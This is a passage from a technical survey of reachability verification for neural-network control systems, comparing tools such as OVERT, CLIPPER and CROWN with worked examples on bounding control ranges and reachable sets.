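| Benchmark | OVERTVerify | OvertPoly | Extra volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.7 s | 1.1 s | 0.5% |
| Cruise control | 111 s | 12 s | 1.5% |
| TORA | 984 s | 562 s | 3.5% |
| Unicycle | 16,348 s | 3,941 s | 59% |

OvertPoly was faster than OVERTVerify on every benchmark except the simplest, but its sets were always looser. The paper concludes that OvertPoly is more precise as well as faster than existing tools, but these measurements don't show better precision than OVERTVerify's. The loss of precision was largest on the unicycle, the only one of the four benchmarks whose dynamics multiply terms in two different state variables, the speed and the cosine or sine of the heading. The TORA result depends heavily on the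 controller. With newly trained networks of three sizes, both tools finished in about two or three seconds, which suggests that the original network accounted for most of the solving time.

The loss of precision is greater in higher dimensions. On a six-variable attitude-control problem, OVERTVerify exceeded a three-hour limit when it analyzed three steps together, while OvertPoly stayed below the limit even with 20. When both tools ran to completion at 20 steps, however, OVERTVerify's sets were smaller by several orders of magnitude. The grid also grows quickly, since ten breakpoints along each of six variables make a million grid points. OvertPoly's basic encoding uses one binary variable per simplex. A more compact encoding numbers the simplices in binary, so about a thousand simplices need only ten binary variables. This cut the running time by 32 per cent on TORA and 16 per cent on the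 unicycle.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) simplifies the enclosures further. Its tool, CLIPPER, replaces an enclosure with one affine lower bound and one affine upper bound over the whole box. The upper bound is valid whatever its slope, because CLIPPER raises it just enough to reach or exceed the enclosure's upper value at every grid point. The bound may be very loose if the box is large or the curvature changes within it. When that happens, CLIPPER splits the box and bounds each part separately. For x² on [−1, 1], the single upper bound is 1. Splitting at zero gives upper bounds of −x on the left and x on the right, and reduces the largest gap from 1 to 0.25, as the width-squared rule predicts.

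Each new bound is valid only over its own part of the domain. If a split doesn't fall on a grid line, CLIPPER extends the part outwards to the nearest grid line, so the bound covers slightly more than it needs to.

CLIPPER verified the unicycle benchmark in 79 seconds, about 50 times faster than OvertPoly. It also handles the network differently and can run on graphics processors, so the speed-up does not come from the bounds on the dynamics alone. A separate test on the unicycle isolated the effect of the bounds. Bounding each factor of a product separately, instead of enclosing the whole product, shrank the reachable set at step 15 by a factor of 3.3 but took seven times as long.

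## Computing the range of control inputs from the network

The control range of a particular network can be much narrower than the actuator limits, but someone has to compute it. Sidrane and colleagues name interval arithmetic, linear relaxation and Lipschitz constants as suitable methods. A verifier can also find the exact range by optimisation, at a higher cost. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to compare these methods:

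u = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]

The output depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, which lies in [−2, 2]. The output is 0 when s is negative, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 1 when s is greater than 1. Its true range is therefore [0, 1].

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes an interval for each neuron in turn, from the input to the output. For a weighted sum, the largest value uses the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. The smallest value uses the opposite ends. ReLU turns an interval [l, h] into [max(0, l), max(0, h)]. For the example network:

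1. The inputs to the two neurons, s and s − 1, lie in [−2, 2] and [−3, 1].
2. After ReLU, the neurons' outputs lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1].
3. The difference lies between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, which gives [−1, 2].

This range is valid but three times as wide as the true one. The first neuron outputs 2 only when s = 2, and the second neuron then outputs 1, so the difference is 1. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range because it keeps a separate interval for each neuron and does not record that both depend on s. The calculation takes about as long as evaluating the network twice.

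### A Lipschitz constant

A *Lipschitz constant* limits how fast a function can change. Write ‖x‖∞ for the largest absolute value among the entries of x. A network N has the Lipschitz constant L if

‖N(x) − N(y)‖∞ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖∞ for all x and y

If a box has centre c and extends a distance r from it in each direction, every output over the box lies within L · r of N(c).

The simplest way to find such an L is to multiply one constant per layer. For a layer of weights, the constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For ReLU, it is 1. In the example, each hidden neuron has the weights 1 and 1, so the hidden layer's constant is 2. The output has the weights 1 and −1, so its constant is also 2, and the product is 4. Since N(0, 0) = 0 and r = 1, the range is [−4, 4].

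The product overstates how fast this network's output can change. If each state changes by at most some amount, s changes by at most twice that amount, and u changes by no more than s does. The smallest valid constant is therefore 2, which gives [−2, 2], still four times as wide as the true range. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) prove in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that the exact range over a box is never wider than L times the width of the box, so a Lipschitz bound can at best match the exact range.

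A single constant for the whole network also can't account for regions where the output is flat. If both states lie in [−1, −0.5], then s is at most −1 and interval arithmetic returns exactly 0, while the product constant gives [−1, 1]. Depth makes the problem worse, since five layers with a constant of 4 each have a product of 1,024.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with two lines. The upper one is the chord between the function's values at the two ends of the neuron's input interval [l, h]. For an input z and l < 0 < h, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The two neurons in the example satisfy

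α₁s ≤ relu(s) ≤ 0.5s + 1

α₂(s − 1) ≤ relu(s − 1) ≤ 0.25s + 0.5

The second neuron enters the output with a minus sign, so an upper bound on u combines the first neuron's upper line with the second neuron's lower line. The lower bound on u does the reverse:

u ≤ 0.5s + 1 − α₂(s − 1) = (0.5 − α₂)s + 1 + α₂

u ≥ α₁s − (0.25s + 0.5) = (α₁ − 0.25)s − 0.5

The terms in s now partly cancel because the method inserts the interval [−2, 2] for s only at the end. This cancellation cannot happen in interval arithmetic. The upper bound is 2 with α₂ = 0 and 3 with α₂ = 1. With α₂ = 0.5, the slope vanishes and the upper bound is 1.5, the lowest possible. The best lower bound is −0.5, with α₁ = 0.25. The optimised range is therefore [−0.5, 1.5].

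*CROWN* is a widely used algorithm of this kind. It starts at the output and works back to the inputs, and the sign of each coefficient determines which line it inserts. The result is a pair of linear functions of the state:

C̲x + d̲ ≤ N(x) ≤ C̄x + d̄

CROWN needs an interval for the input of every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. According to Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan's *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), these intervals can come from interval arithmetic or from CROWN itself. They note that interval arithmetic is the special case of CROWN in which every line is horizontal. For k layers of M neurons, they give CROWN's running time as proportional to k²M³, so doubling the neurons per layer can make it take eight times as long.

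In its usual form, CROWN sets α to 1 if h is larger than −l and to 0 if h is smaller, instead of searching for the best slopes. For the second neuron, with the interval [−3, 1], this gives α₂ = 0 and an upper bound of 2. The first neuron's interval is symmetric, so the rule doesn't determine α₁. Choosing α₁ = 0 gives a lower bound of −1, and α₁ = 1 gives −2. On this network, plain CROWN is therefore no tighter than interval arithmetic.

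The optimised form, often written α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the range. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without losing soundness. Each step repeats the backward pass, so a tighter range takes more computation.

### Exact range analysis

The binary variables in the mixed-integer encoding make each neuron either active (passes its input through) or inactive (outputs zero). To find the control range, a solver minimises and then maximises u over all states in the box. The example has four combinations:

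| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible values of s | Output u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | s |
| Active | Active | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | None | None |

The result is exactly [0, 1]. With n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations, although solvers rule out most of them without examining each one. Everett notes that solving times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size and that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

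Letting the binary variables take fractional values turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For this network, the linear program gives the range [−0.5, 1.5], the same as linear relaxation with the best slopes. The maximum of 1.5 occurs at s = 1, where the chord lies 0.5 above the first ReLU and the second neuron contributes nothing. A tighter bound requires distinguishing at least some of the cases.

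With an exact encoding, loose bounds on the hidden neurons don't change the computed range. If the verifier used [−10, 10] for the input of each neuron in the example, the mixed-integer answer would still be [0, 1], although bounds this loose would make a larger problem slower to solve. But in a linear relaxation, wider intervals loosen the result. OVERT uses an exact encoding, so it can compute its neuron bounds with a Lipschitz-based algorithm even if they are loose.

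A solver that stops early can still give a valid range. At any moment it has the best output found so far and a bound that no output can exceed. The upper limit of the range should be the bound, because the best output found is too low. Sidrane and colleagues always use the bound when they compute reachable sets, even after the solver has finished, because of rounding errors.

*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, is an early statement of the task. Its algorithm alternates a fast local search with a mixed-integer query. In the example, a local search for the maximum that starts at s = −1 gets stuck at u = 0 because the output is flat there. The query then finds a state with a noticeably larger output. The local search climbs from there to u = 1, and the next query proves that no state gives a noticeably larger output.

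Current verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN combine optimised slopes with case distinctions and stop once the bound is tight enough to prove the property. In the example, splitting on the sign of s is enough. If s is at most 0, both neurons are inactive and u = 0. If s is between 0 and 2, the first neuron is active and the second neuron's input lies in [−1, 1]. The relaxed bounds then become s/2 ≤ u ≤ 1, so the range over both cases is [0, 1].

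The table summarises the results for the example:

| Method | Computed range |
|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | [0, 1] |
| Linear relaxation, best slopes | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| Linear relaxation, α₁ = α₂ = 0 | [−1, 2] |
| Interval arithmetic | [−1, 2] |
| Smallest Lipschitz constant (2) | [−2, 2] |
| Product of layer constants (4) | [−4, 4] |

### Splitting the states

A verifier can also split the box of states into smaller boxes, bound the output over each, and take the union. Splitting the example at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 makes four boxes. Linear relaxation with the best slopes is exact on all four, so its union is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic is exact on three, but it still returns [−1, 2] on the box where both states lie in [0, 1], so its union is no tighter than the bound before splitting. Further splits tighten the interval bounds only gradually. On boxes of width 0.1 where s exceeds 1, interval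 arithmetic returns [0.8, 1.2] for an output that is always 1.

Everett describes a simulation-guided method that avoids cutting boxes whose bounds are already good. It first runs the network on random states and records the interval of outputs. If the computed range for a box lies inside that interval, further cutting cannot narrow the final answer, so the method stops cutting that box. In the example, random states soon produce outputs of exactly 0 and exactly 1, because half of the box has output 0 and an eighth has output 1. Three of the four smaller boxes then need no more cutting. The samples affect only where the method cuts, so a poor sample wastes time but doesn't make the range invalid.

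### Actuator limits as a control range

If the model clips control inputs to the actuator limits, the verifier can use those limits as a first control range without analyzing the network. This is especially useful in a backward search, because the relevant states are not known at the start.

Cutting a commanded value v off at a and b, or *clipping* it, takes only two ReLU neurons:

clip(v) = a + relu(v − a) − relu(v − b)

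With a = 0, b = 1 and v = x₁ + x₂, this is the example network. A verifier that receives a clipped controller in this form can therefore return a range that exceeds the limits, as interval arithmetic did with [−1, 2]. Intersecting the computed range with the limits fixes this. The intersection of two valid ranges is also valid and at least as tight as either one.

Some networks instead limit their output smoothly. If the last operation is u = 5 · tanh(v), the output stays between −5 and 5 at every state. Because tanh is curved, a mixed-integer program cannot represent it exactly, but OVERT can bound it with line segments, just as it bounds the sine.

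Leaving the clip out of the model can reverse the predicted direction of motion. Suppose the pendulum's motor can apply a torque of at most 1 in either direction, and the controller is again π(x) = −(θ + ω). At θ = 1 and ω = 1, the model without the clip gave a next angular velocity of −0.43, so the rod is swinging back towards the vertical. With the clip, the velocity is 1 + 0.168 − 0.8, or about 0.37, so the rod is still falling. A proof about the model without the clip doesn't apply to this motor, even if the verifier computed the range accurately.

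Saturation also affects the choice between the motor's limits and a computed range. Far from the upright position, the controller may command more torque than the motor can supply, so the limits are the best range available. Close to the upright position, the commands are small, and a range computed from the network can be far tighter than the limits.

### The states for which a range holds

Without a clip or a similar limit, a computed range is valid only over the states used to compute it, as the pendulum controller showed earlier. The linear bounds from CROWN have the same restriction. In the example, the bound u ≤ 0.5s + 1 holds for s in [−2, 2]. At x₁ = x₂ = −2, where s = −4, it gives u ≤ −1, but the network outputs 0. The bounds remain valid on any smaller box inside the original, so a verifier can compute them once and reuse them. Jafarpour and colleagues save time this way by running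 CROWN on a coarse division of the states and reusing each result on finer pieces.

Reusing bounds loses some tightness, because a smaller box usually allows tighter lines. The computed range grows with the box even where the true range stays the same. Over [−3, 3] for both states, the example network still outputs only values in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic returns [−5, 6].

### What an independent range loses

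Treating the torque as free already produced a spurious counterexample for the pendulum. Over many steps, the same simplification can make even an exact control range useless. Take a system with one state variable and a linear controller:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t),  u(t) = −0.5 · x(t),  x(0) in [−1, 1]

The closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5 · x(t), so the true set halves at every step. The exact control range over [−1, 1] is [−0.5, 0.5]. If the verifier treats u as an independent interval, the largest next state is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This combines the state 1 with the input 0.5, which the controller would apply only at the state −1. The control range over the new set [−1.5, 1.5] is [−0.75, 0.75], and the set then grows to [−2.25, 2.25].

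| Step | True set | Set computed with an independent range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 10 | about ±0.001 | about ±57.7 |

A better range method cannot help here, because the range is already exact at every step. The computed set grows by half at each step because the calculation adds the sizes of two effects that oppose each other. Jafarpour and colleagues describe this as treating the controller as an adversary. A stronger correction from the controller widens its range and makes the computed result worse.

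Splitting the states into smaller boxes restores part of the connection between state and input, since a small box of states allows only a small interval of inputs. If the verifier cuts the interval into n equal pieces at every step, the size of the computed set is multiplied by 0.5 + 1/n per step. With two pieces the set stays the same size, with four it shrinks to 0.75 of its previous size, and with ten to 0.6. But ten pieces along each of four state variables make 10,000 boxes per step.

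### Keeping the controller's dependence on the state

The linear functions from CROWN depend on x, so a verifier can substitute them into the plant's equation before computing intervals. In the scalar example, the lower and upper functions are both −0.5x, so x + u becomes 0.5x. The step therefore multiplies the interval's width by 0.5, instead of the 1.5 that results from treating the range of u as independent of x.

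With a real network, the bounds have some gap, for example −0.5x − δ ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.5x + δ. The next state then lies within 0.5|x| + δ of zero. The set keeps shrinking until it reaches ±2δ. It can shrink further if the verifier recomputes the bounds on the smaller set and finds a smaller δ.

The best lines for the range are not always the best lines for the closed loop. Suppose that the example network controls a plant whose first state changes to x₁ − u. A lower bound on the next x₁ needs an upper bound on u. The line with the lowest maximum is the horizontal one, u ≤ 1.5, and it gives a next state of at least −1 − 1.5 = −2.5. The line u ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 has a maximum of 2, but it gives

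x₁ − u ≥ 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1 ≥ −2

The true minimum is −1. A tool that optimises its slopes should therefore optimise them for the next state rather than the control range.

Jafarpour and colleagues compare three degrees of connection on a continuous-time system with two states:

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂

ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u,  u = −3x₁ − 3x₂

The task is to find boxes |x₁| ≤ ξ₁, |x₂| ≤ ξ₂ that no trajectory leaves. The system is stable even without the controller, so this should be easy.

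With an independent control range, no such box exists. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = ξ₂, the range includes the input 3ξ₂, which the controller applies at the opposite point of the box. With this input, ẋ₂ = −2ξ₂ + 3ξ₂ = ξ₂ is positive, so the state leaves the box.

A continuous trajectory can leave the box only through an edge, so a second method computes the control range for each edge separately. On the edge x₂ = ξ₂, the controller outputs −3x₁ − 3ξ₂. The method still treats the plant's x₁ and the controller's −3x₁ as independent, which makes their combined effect as large as 4ξ₁. The condition for ẋ₂ ≤ 0 is therefore 4ξ₁ ≤ 5ξ₂. Together with the condition for the other edges, it certifies every box with ξ₁/ξ₂ between 0.5 and 1.25. Jafarpour and colleagues call this the interconnection-based approach.

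Their interaction-based approach first adds the terms, which gives ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 5x₂. The condition becomes 2ξ₁ ≤ 5ξ₂, and the method certifies ratios ξ₁/ξ₂ from 0.5 to 2.5. They prove that, for linear plants, this approach gives sets at least as tight as the interconnection-based approach does.

A nonlinear plant needs an extra step, because its response to u may depend on both u and the state. The interaction-based approach bounds the plant's partial derivatives over the current box of states and the control range, then combines these bounds with CROWN's lines. It expands the plant's equation from a corner of the box, so every displacement has a known sign, which determines which derivative bound to use.

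The control range matters even when the verifier keeps the exact relation between x and u. Take x(t+1) = x(t) + sin u(t) with u = −0.5x and x in [−1, 1]. Expanding sin u around zero gives sin u = q · u, where q lies between the smallest and largest values of the cosine over the control range. Over the exact range [−0.5, 0.5], q is between 0.878 and 1, so the next state is at most 1 − 0.5 × 0.878 = 0.561 in size. Over a loose range of [−2, 2], q can be as low as −0.416, which raises the bound to 1.208, and the computed set would grow.

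Digital controllers also weaken the link between the current state and the control input u. They read the state at fixed times and hold u constant in between, so u depends on the state at the last reading. In a continuous-time analysis, the interaction-based approach must therefore add an error bound for how far the state has moved since that reading.

### Taylor models and joint encodings

Linear functions fit a strongly curved controller badly over a large box. A *Taylor model* instead uses a polynomial plus an interval, the *remainder*, that bounds the error. The verifier writes both the current state and the control input as polynomials in the initial state and substitutes them into the plant's equations. Terms that depend on the same initial state can then cancel. Jafarpour and colleagues list Verisig 2.0, POLAR and JuliaReach among the tools that combine function approximations of the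 plant and the controller. They say these tools capture the helpful interaction between the two but are often slow and generally don't scale well to large systems.

The remainder is an independent interval, so it suffers from the original problem. Suppose the controller's polynomial in the scalar example is −0.5x, with an error of at most 0.001. If the state has a remainder of size e, ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic gives the next state a remainder of 1.5e + 0.001. After ten steps, the remainder is about 0.113. The true set is then about ±0.001, so the bound is still loose, but about 500 times tighter than the ±57.7 from the independent range.

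A *joint encoding* represents the controller exactly. Sidrane and colleagues put the ReLU network and the bounds on the plant into one mixed-integer program that uses the same state variables for both. To find the next set, the solver minimises and maximises each state variable separately. For the scalar example, it maximises x + u subject to u = −0.5x and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and returns 0.5. The constraint u = −0.5x rules out combining state 1 with input 0.5.

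This program needs a separate control range only when u appears inside a nonlinear term of the plant. The solver runs twice for every state variable, and each run takes as much computation as exact range analysis with the plant's constraints added.

### Measured comparisons

Jafarpour and colleagues tested the effect of the link on a four-variable vehicle model. The controller had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons each. They had trained it on 1.3 million examples from an optimisation-based controller that steers the vehicle to the origin around an obstacle. They compared three ways of feeding CROWN's bounds into the plant:

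- The "global" version uses the control range over the whole box.
- The "hybrid" version computes the lines once for the whole box and evaluates them separately on each face.
- The "local" version recomputes the lines for every face, which requires one run of CROWN per state variable.

On this problem, the hybrid and local versions produced sets of similar size, much smaller than those of the global version. The hybrid version took about as long as the global one and much less time than the local one.

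For ReLU networks, the paper also states a theorem that the local sets always lie inside the hybrid sets, and the hybrid sets inside the global ones. The proof assumes that CROWN's bounds tighten whenever the box shrinks, but the usual slope rule can violate this. For a single ReLU, it gives a lower bound of 0 over [−2, 1.9] but −1 over the smaller interval [−1, 1.9]. The sets are still valid, but the theorem's ranking of the three versions doesn't hold for every choice of slopes.

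In the interaction-aware analysis, Jafarpour and colleagues used the same vehicle model over 1.5 seconds. Using an independent control range was fastest but gave the loosest sets. The interconnection-based approach took slightly longer to run and gave tighter sets. The interaction-based approach was notably slower because it has to bound the derivatives. It was more accurate at first but lost accuracy over longer periods, which they attribute to the derivative bounds becoming looser. Intersecting the sets from these two approaches gave tighter sets than either approach alone. A refinement that changes one variable at a time, and so bounds some derivatives over smaller boxes, also improved the interaction-based sets considerably and barely affected the running time.

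The interconnection-based version requires less computation and is sometimes sufficient. For the adaptive cruise-control benchmark from ARCH-COMP, it was enough to prove that the cars keep a safe distance for five seconds.

A linear plant makes it possible to compare the tools more precisely. The *double integrator* models a mass whose acceleration is the control input, and its state consists of position and velocity. Jafarpour and colleagues computed five steps from a square of side 0.5 with their tool ReachMM and with three competing methods, each at a fast and a slow setting:

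| Method | Fast setting: time, area | Slow setting: time, area |
|---|---|---|
| ReachMM | 0.10 s, 0.062 | 1.76 s, 0.0099 |
| ReachLP, uniform splitting | 0.21 s, 0.15 | 3.15 s, 0.010 |
| ReachLP, simulation-guided splitting | 0.91 s, 0.53 | 2.16 s, 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.96 s, 0.54 | 3.68 s, 0.012 |

ReachLP bounds the closed loop by linear programming, and ReachLipBnB combines Lipschitz bounds with repeated splitting. With enough splitting, even Lipschitz bounds gave an area within about 20 per cent of the best result, although they took twice as long. For linear plants, the interaction-based bounds coincide with a known result from ReachLP. ReachMM's advantage over ReachLP in this table therefore probably comes from where it splits the states and from its implementation, not from tighter bounds on the network.

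Jafarpour and colleagues cite NNV as a tool that passes the network's full output range to the plant. In Sidrane and colleagues' OVERT experiments on the 25-step pendulum benchmark, the sides of NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude longer than OVERT's during the first 20 steps. Not all of this difference comes from the control range, since OVERT also combined the equations of several steps at three points in the run.

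From step 21 onwards, NNV's sets reached sizes of around a million and no longer contained the true states, which were still close to zero. Sidrane and colleagues consider numerical errors the likely cause. Conservative bounds should only make a proof fail, but these sets were no longer valid bounds.

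## Forward reachability: a new domain at every step

In a forward method, the user specifies only the initial set X₀, the unsafe or goal states, and the number of steps. The user doesn't have to choose an operating domain, because each computed set serves as the approximation domain for the next step.

The chain is sound by induction. The first domain, A(0), is X₀, which contains every possible state at step 0. If A(t) contains R(t), the bounds that the verifier builds over A(t) hold for every state in R(t), so the set it computes from them contains R(t+1) and can serve as A(t+1).

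The verifier therefore has to rebuild its bounds on the plant and the network at every step, unless the new set lies inside the old one.

### How looseness grows

The induction guarantees that each set is large enough, but not that it is tight. Take a plant with one state variable, x(t+1) = 2 sin x(t) + u(t), and the controller u = −1.5x. Suppose the current set is [−r, r] and the verifier bounds the sine with two parallel lines, kx − δ and kx + δ. Here k = (sin r)/r is the slope of the chord between the two ends of the curve, and δ is the largest gap between chord and curve. The verifier substitutes the controller exactly, so the next state lies within

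|2k − 1.5| · r + 2δ

of zero. The table compares two initial sets of nearly the same size:

| Step | True set from ±1.9 | Computed set | True set from ±2.1 | Computed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.90 | ±1.90 | ±2.10 | ±2.10 |
| 1 | ±0.96 | ±1.65 | ±1.42 | ±2.30 |
| 2 | ±0.24 | ±0.95 | ±0.24 | ±3.06 |
| 3 | ±0.11 | ±0.31 | ±0.11 | ±6.35 |

The true system settles towards zero from both starting sets. In the run from ±2.1, the term 2δ starts at 0.88, which is just enough to make the computed set grow. The wider set has a looser sine bound, so 2δ rises to 1.09 at the next step and then to 1.92. In the run from ±1.9, 2δ falls from 0.69 to 0.48 and then to 0.10. The threshold for growth lies just above ±2, where nothing about the physical system changes.

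### Concrete and symbolic sets

Boxes add looseness even when every bound is exact. Suppose a plant turns the point (x₁, x₂) by 45 degrees about the origin at each step, and both variables start in [−1, 1]. The smallest box around the turned square reaches ±1.41 in each variable. A concrete computation then turns this whole box, including corners that no trajectory can reach, and the next box extends to ±2. After eight steps the computed box extends to ±16, although the true square is back where it started. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*.

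A symbolic computation keeps the equations of all eight steps and computes a box only at the end, which again gives ±1. For a nonlinear plant, Sidrane and colleagues extend their mixed-integer program from one step to n. Only x(0) has to lie in the starting set, and the bounds on the plant and the network link each state to the next.

The program has to contain those bounds before the solver starts. To include the pendulum's seventh step, the verifier needs lines that bound the sine over every angle possible at that step, and an input interval for every neuron in the seventh copy of the network. The symbolic equations can't supply these intervals until the solver runs, so OVERT takes them from its one-step concrete sets.

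If both use the same bounds, the symbolic set at each step is never larger than the concrete set. Any solution of the n-step program is also a sequence of one-step solutions, so its state at each step lies in that step's concrete set.

However, symbolic computation doesn't remove the looseness that comes from a wide domain. In the sine example, computing two steps together from ±2.1 with the same lines gives ±3.06, the same result as two concrete steps. With only one variable, the set is an interval, which a box represents exactly, so all the looseness comes from the sine bounds.

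Symbolic problems also grow because every step adds another copy of the network and of the plant's bounds. *Polyhedral Enclosures*, by Akinwande and colleagues, reduces this growth by using a graph that records which variables depend on which others and by omitting the parts of each optimisation problem that cannot affect its answer.

### OVERT's hybrid algorithm

OVERT combines the two kinds of computation. It takes one-step concrete sets most of the time and replaces the accumulated result with a symbolic set at chosen steps. Its Algorithm 3 receives the system, the initial set and a list of interval lengths. For the pendulum the list would be [10, 10, 5], which puts symbolic sets at steps 10, 20 and 25. The algorithm runs as follows:

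1. Lines 2 and 3 store the initial set twice, once as the starting set for the next symbolic query and once as the current domain.
2. Lines 4 and 5 create two empty lists, one for reachable sets and one for bounds.
3. Line 6 takes the next interval length n, and line 7 starts a loop that runs n − 1 times.
4. Inside the loop, lines 8 and 9 bound the system over the current domain and store the bounds. Lines 10 and 11 compute a one-step set from them, make it the current domain and store it.
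5. After the loop, lines 12 and 13 bound the system once more, over the last one-step set. The list now holds bounds for all n steps.
6. Lines 14 and 15 compute the symbolic set for step n from the stored bounds and the starting set, and store the result.
7. Lines 16 and 17 make the symbolic set both the current domain and the new starting set. The algorithm then returns to line 6, and line 18 returns all the sets when the list of intervals runs out.

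In the first interval of the pendulum run, the loop produces concrete sets for steps 1 to 9, and the symbolic query produces the set for step 10. The concrete set for step 11 is computed from this tighter set, so the symbolic query also tightens the domains for all later bounds.

As printed, the algorithm never empties the list of bounds. By step 20 the list holds bounds for all 20 steps, but the symbolic query covers only the last 10. A program that used the first 10 entries would apply a sine bound built for angles between 1 and 1.2 to a pendulum that has already swung towards the vertical. An implementation therefore has to clear the list after each symbolic query or use only the newest n entries.

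### What the symbolic steps cost

Sidrane and colleagues compared the hybrid sets with purely concrete ones on four kinds of system:

| System | State variables | Steps | Symbolic sets at steps | Gain over concrete sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | Decides whether the proof succeeds |
| TORA | 4 | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | Smaller than for the pendulum |
| Car | 4 | 10 | 5, 10 | Smaller than for the pendulum |
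| Cruise control | 6 | 55 | 20, 40, 55 | Modest |

For the pendulum, the hybrid method proved that the angle stays above the limit with each of two networks. The concrete sets were too loose to prove it. With the larger network, the concrete run took less than 4 minutes. The hybrid run took just under 12 minutes and consisted of 22 one-step queries, two ten-step queries and one five-step query.

The researchers had to place symbolic sets closer together on TORA and the car because longer queries became too large, which they say partly explains the smaller gain. They attribute the modest gain on cruise control to properties of that closed loop. The best interval length therefore depends on the system, and the user has to choose it.

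A verifier can avoid computing the final box. OVERT's *feasibility* query adds the unsafe condition to the constraints and checks whether any solution exists. If none does, the system cannot be unsafe at that step. This spares the solver from finding the exact minimum and maximum of every state variable, and it avoids the looseness a box would add. On the TORA problem with the largest network, it cut the time from just over 18 hours to less than 9 minutes, and on the smaller pendulum problem from 99 seconds to 77.

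These feasibility queries still use one-step concrete sets as domains. On the pendulum, OVERT ran all 25 steps this way, with no symbolic sets to tighten the chain, and proved the property. The same kind of chain was too loose to prove the property directly, so a set can be narrow enough to serve as a domain even when it is too wide to settle whether the property holds.

With explicit sets, one computation can answer several questions. For the car, none of the computed sets overlapped the goal region, which proves that no trajectory reaches the goal within ten steps. A failed attempt to prove that the car reaches the goal would not have settled whether it can. The result is unsurprising because ten steps last only 2 seconds and the car starts about 10.5 units from the origin at a speed of 1.5.

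### Between control updates

So far the plant has moved in discrete steps, but the plants in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks follow differential equations, and their controllers read the state at fixed times. Johnson and colleagues list control periods of 0.1 seconds for cruise control, 0.2 seconds for the unicycle and 1 second for TORA. The plant keeps moving during each period, so the bounds on its dynamics have to hold for every state it passes through.

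Suppose the pendulum starts at θ = 1 and ω = 1, with the torque held at −2 for 0.1 seconds. In continuous time, θ changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at the rate 2 sin θ − 16, which is about −14.3. The angle rises to about 1.035 after 0.07 seconds, then falls to about 1.028 by the end of the period. A verifier that checked only the start and end of the period would miss the highest angle, and a sine bound built for [1, 1.03] would be invalid for part of the motion.

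The difficulty is circular again, because the verifier needs bounds to compute the motion and needs to know the motion to choose where the bounds must hold. A *Picard enclosure* resolves this by guessing a box and then checking the guess. Let the plant be ẋ = f(x), with the control input held constant, and let h be the length of the time interval. A box B passes the check if

X + [0, h] · f(B) ⊆ B

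where X is the set of starting states and f(B) is a box containing every rate of change possible in B. As long as a trajectory is in B, its rate of change lies in f(B), so by time h it cannot have moved beyond the set on the left. That set is inside B, so the trajectory never gets out.

For the pendulum, a first guess might be θ in [0.95, 1.05] and ω in [−0.5, 1.1]. The angle changes at a rate between −0.5 and 1.1, so the check gives θ in [0.95, 1.11], which is not inside the guess. The verifier widens the interval for θ to [0.9, 1.2] and repeats the check. The result for θ is still [0.95, 1.11], and the sine is now between 0.78 and 0.94, which gives ω in [−0.45, 1]. Both intervals lie inside the new guess, so the box is valid for the whole period and the verifier can bound the sine over [0.9, 1.2].

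The check can fail for every box if the interval is too long. For ẋ = x starting at x = 1, a box [1, b] passes over an interval of length h only if 1 + h · b ≤ b. With h = 0.5, the smallest valid b is 2, while the true maximum of x is 1.65. With h = 0.1, the smallest valid b is 1.11 and the true maximum is 1.105. For h = 1 or more, no box passes. A tool can therefore divide one control period into several shorter integration steps, each with its own enclosure.

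Flow\*, a tool for differential equations, uses a Picard enclosure in this way and then computes a tighter Taylor model inside it. The verifier CROWN-Reach uses Flow\* for the plant. When Akinwande and colleagues adapted CROWN-Reach to discrete-time problems for their comparison with CLIPPER, they removed the enclosure and its error term because both only cover motion within an integration step. Taylor-model errors still accumulated from step to step. All the plants in that comparison are discretised, so the certificates don't cover motion between steps.

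### Faster controllers and continuous actuation

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) tests whether shorter time steps can approach continuous time, using an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, guided by a camera. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centre line and its heading error. A second network stands in for the camera by generating an image from the state, so the whole controller is a function of the state and two noise variables.

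The researchers divided the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells and computed which cells the aircraft can reach from each cell in one step. They then searched backwards from the unsafe cells to find the starting cells from which the aircraft is certain to stay on the runway:

| Control updates per second | Cells reported as verified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
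| Continuous | 84% |

More frequent control updates made verification harder here, although they normally improve control. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues explain that updating more often requires more steps to cover the same time, and the abstraction error accumulates at each step.

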